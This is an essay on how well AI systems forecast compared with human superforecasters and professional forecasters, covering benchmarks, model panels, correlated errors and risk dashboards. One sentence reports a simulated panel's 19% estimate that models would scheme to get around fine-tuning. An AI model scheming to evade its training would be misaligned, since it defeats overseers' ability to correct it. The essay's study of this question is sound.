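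The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

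The p-values for a difference in accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest gap in either direction.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. To compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later, the institute has to extrapolate statistically, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

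Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises further objections. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are also close to data questions.

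Another problem is that AI systems can copy market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's market scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast events a month away, but few questions about AI in 2030 have good prices to copy.

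### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. In the spring 2026 contest, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
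|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. Bots that gave the outcome 50% would trail the professionals by 20 points if the professionals gave it 61%, and by 0.26 points if they gave it 50.13%.

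The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. So the bots have closed most of the gap since 2025, but either side could still be somewhat better. Individual professionals did better than the team result might suggest. Four of the ten beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

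A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, levelling off at about 50 bots. Metaculus suggests that the extra bots were less skilled. An organiser should therefore choose a few good systems instead of collecting as many as possible.

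AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### When models read each other's forecasts

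Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion helps language models as it sometimes helps people. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The models' training had ended before the questions appeared.

Models worked in groups of three. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others had three copies of the same model. Each model first made a forecast alone. It then received all three forecasts and their reasoning, along with a prompt to compare the arguments and update its own forecast.

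Schneider and Schramm also varied the information they gave the models. For each question, they used an AI model to condense Metaculus comments into three separate pieces of information. In some groups every model got all three, and in others each model got a different one. The table shows the logarithmic score of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
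|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models with the same information made better forecasts after reading each other's. The gain was about 4%, roughly the same as raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Groups of different models with divided information improved by a similar amount, but their results varied too much for the change to be statistically significant. Copies of one model didn't benefit and may have done slightly worse.

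A second chance to think probably doesn't explain the gain, since the copies had one too. Convergence alone probably doesn't explain it either, because a group's median usually changes very little when its forecasts move towards the middle. But the result is fragile, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple testing. A standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125.

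The experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling facts. The extra information didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts even before they saw each other's answers. The information may not have been useful, or the short summaries may have lost important details. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites work in which models given different evidence avoided herding and made more substantial revisions than models given the same evidence.

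### Simulated Delphi panels

Some researchers have built Delphi panels out of language models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to get probabilities for the parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In their example, the argument was that an AI system couldn't meaningfully help cyberattackers.

One panel had 50 "experts", all copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five Delphi rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

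Barrett and colleagues first tried the simulated panel on 100 Metaculus questions posted after the model's training ended. They found it better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, although the crowd's forecasts were more recent. But calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated if it matches how often the events happen. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the crowd.

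The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about the safety case was justified. It put the chance at 73% for the doubt that attackers have data that would undermine the evaluation, and at 19% for the doubt that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. The other six estimates were between 62% and 71%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

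That shows the method is repeatable, but a model with a consistent bias would be just as repeatable. The researchers set a high level of randomness to get varied answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that averaging helps when forecasters' errors are only weakly correlated, which is different from their answers being varied. Fifty copies of one model can give varied answers while sharing the same mistakes. Giving models different personas doesn't seem to solve this, since it led to little or no improvement in informal Metaculus experiments.

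Safety cases also need very precise probabilities. For a fragment with seven independent parts, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each part. If confidence in each part were 95%, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. They think a panel combining people and models would work better.

*Scalable Delphi* provides a more relevant test for forecasting AI capabilities. Panels of five AI personas estimated how well an AI system would do on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing other systems' results. Panels run on the two strongest models tested had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other systems. On one benchmark, the panels did worst when the system they were estimating was better than every system they had seen, as is nearly always the case in forecasts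 of AI progress.

### Extra panelists

An organiser who adds AI forecasts to a panel should usually report them separately. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

Counting every run of a model as a separate forecast can let one model determine the panel's result. Suppose 40 people have a median forecast of 50%, and an organiser adds 50 runs of a model that all forecast 70%. The pooled median becomes 70%, whatever the people forecast. The organiser could prevent this by combining each model's runs into one forecast before adding it to the panel.

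Even different models may not be fully independent panelists. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula given earlier for combining correlated forecasts, averaging three equally accurate models with that correlation would leave 85% of a single model's error variance. Adding more such models could not reduce it below 77%.

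Spiro contrasts this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. His measure subtracts the outcome, coded 0 or 1, from each forecast. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50% for unrelated reasons would have highly correlated errors on this measure, because they face the same outcomes. The models were also fairly old and couldn't search.

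*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) provides better evidence because it compares the models' forecasts with each other directly. The strongest models gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest model to replace in the best combination because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Organisers should therefore choose AI panelists partly for how different their errors are.

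### Research assistants and question checkers

AI systems can also help panelists without making forecasts of their own. A model with search could have corrected the outdated programming record that misled some of the AI Digest's respondents. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, assistance can help even when researchers instruct the assistant to be overconfident, so it isn't clear why assistance works. People may benefit just from having to think through the question.

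Organizers can use models to check questions before the panel sees them. In *Scalable Delphi*, simulated experts gave systematically different answers from human experts on part of a ransomware study. Their rationales showed that they had read an ambiguous condition differently. When the researchers clarified the condition and reran the question, the estimates became consistent. Rerunning a question with a human panel could mean recalling everyone months later.

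If all the panelists use the same assistant, they may make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He found no clear sign that the crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts beyond what would be expected from both being closer to the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. A simple precaution is to collect a private forecast from each panelist before they consult the assistant and another afterwards.

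Someone also has to check the assistant's work. Bot makers report that bots have made errors with units and treated an open question as already resolved. Good Judgment uses AI to generate questions and write reports, but always keeps people involved in its client work.

### Running the same forecasts again and again

A LEAP survey takes weeks, and LEAP pays each expert about $167 for five or six answers. The best bots in the late 2025 Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, organisers can repeat a forecast after every important event.

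The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four high-scoring models. The table compares the dashboard's September 2026 forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity with LEAP experts' answers to a similar question a few months earlier.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | Four models' median | LEAP experts |
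|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated forecasters.

The dashboard also shows how the forecasts depend on AI capabilities. Each model predicts what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, will be in six months. It then forecasts the risk of catastrophe assuming the score reaches the 75th percentile of that prediction. In September, the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption. Few human panelists would want to answer so many linked questions every month.

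Frequent updates can be misleading when the models change. If a new model replaces an old one and the risk forecast rises from 6% to 8%, the world may have become more dangerous, or the new model may just tend to give higher estimates. Running both models on the same day would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether AI could replace the human panel

AI systems are much cheaper than a panel and, on some questions, about as accurate as very good forecasters. But the questions used to measure that accuracy covered many subjects and mostly resolved within months. Whether the systems can forecast AI capabilities five years ahead is unknown, and questions that have already resolved are a poor test, because a model trained on text written in 2026 may have seen the benchmark scores from 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that telling the model to act as if it hadn't seen them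 doesn't work. Researchers could use an older model trained before the results were published, but they would then be testing a weaker forecaster.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress so far. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but AI solved one in September.

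Models are also weak on conditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its researchers told Alexander that the models were probably still worse than top superforecasters, and that a new test would take a few more months. Many policy questions are conditional, as are the dashboard's forecasts for higher and lower capability scores.

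Policymakers often also want to know about causes. Suppose governments are most likely to require licences for large training runs when AI is already improving quickly. A correct conditional forecast would then associate licences with fast progress, even if licences slow it down. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

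Human panels have some of the same faults, as Todd's review of forecasts about AI progress showed. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd tended to overestimate and underestimate in the same subject areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five areas). The models may have learned these biases from what people wrote. Shared error is a poor reason to prefer people, but replacing them with models might not remove it.

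Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The statistical case for this is good when the two make different mistakes. If people and models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 5%. Averaging would not have changed the forecast on the Millennium problem, because both gave 5%.

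People on a panel may still know things that models can't find, such as why an experiment failed or which training method a laboratory has abandoned. The experiment with the GPT-4 Turbo assistant supports giving them AI help, but it doesn't show that they would then forecast better than today's best AI systems working alone. Organisers could test this by scoring three forecasts on the same questions about AI capabilities: the people's, the models' and a combination of the two with weights fixed in advance.
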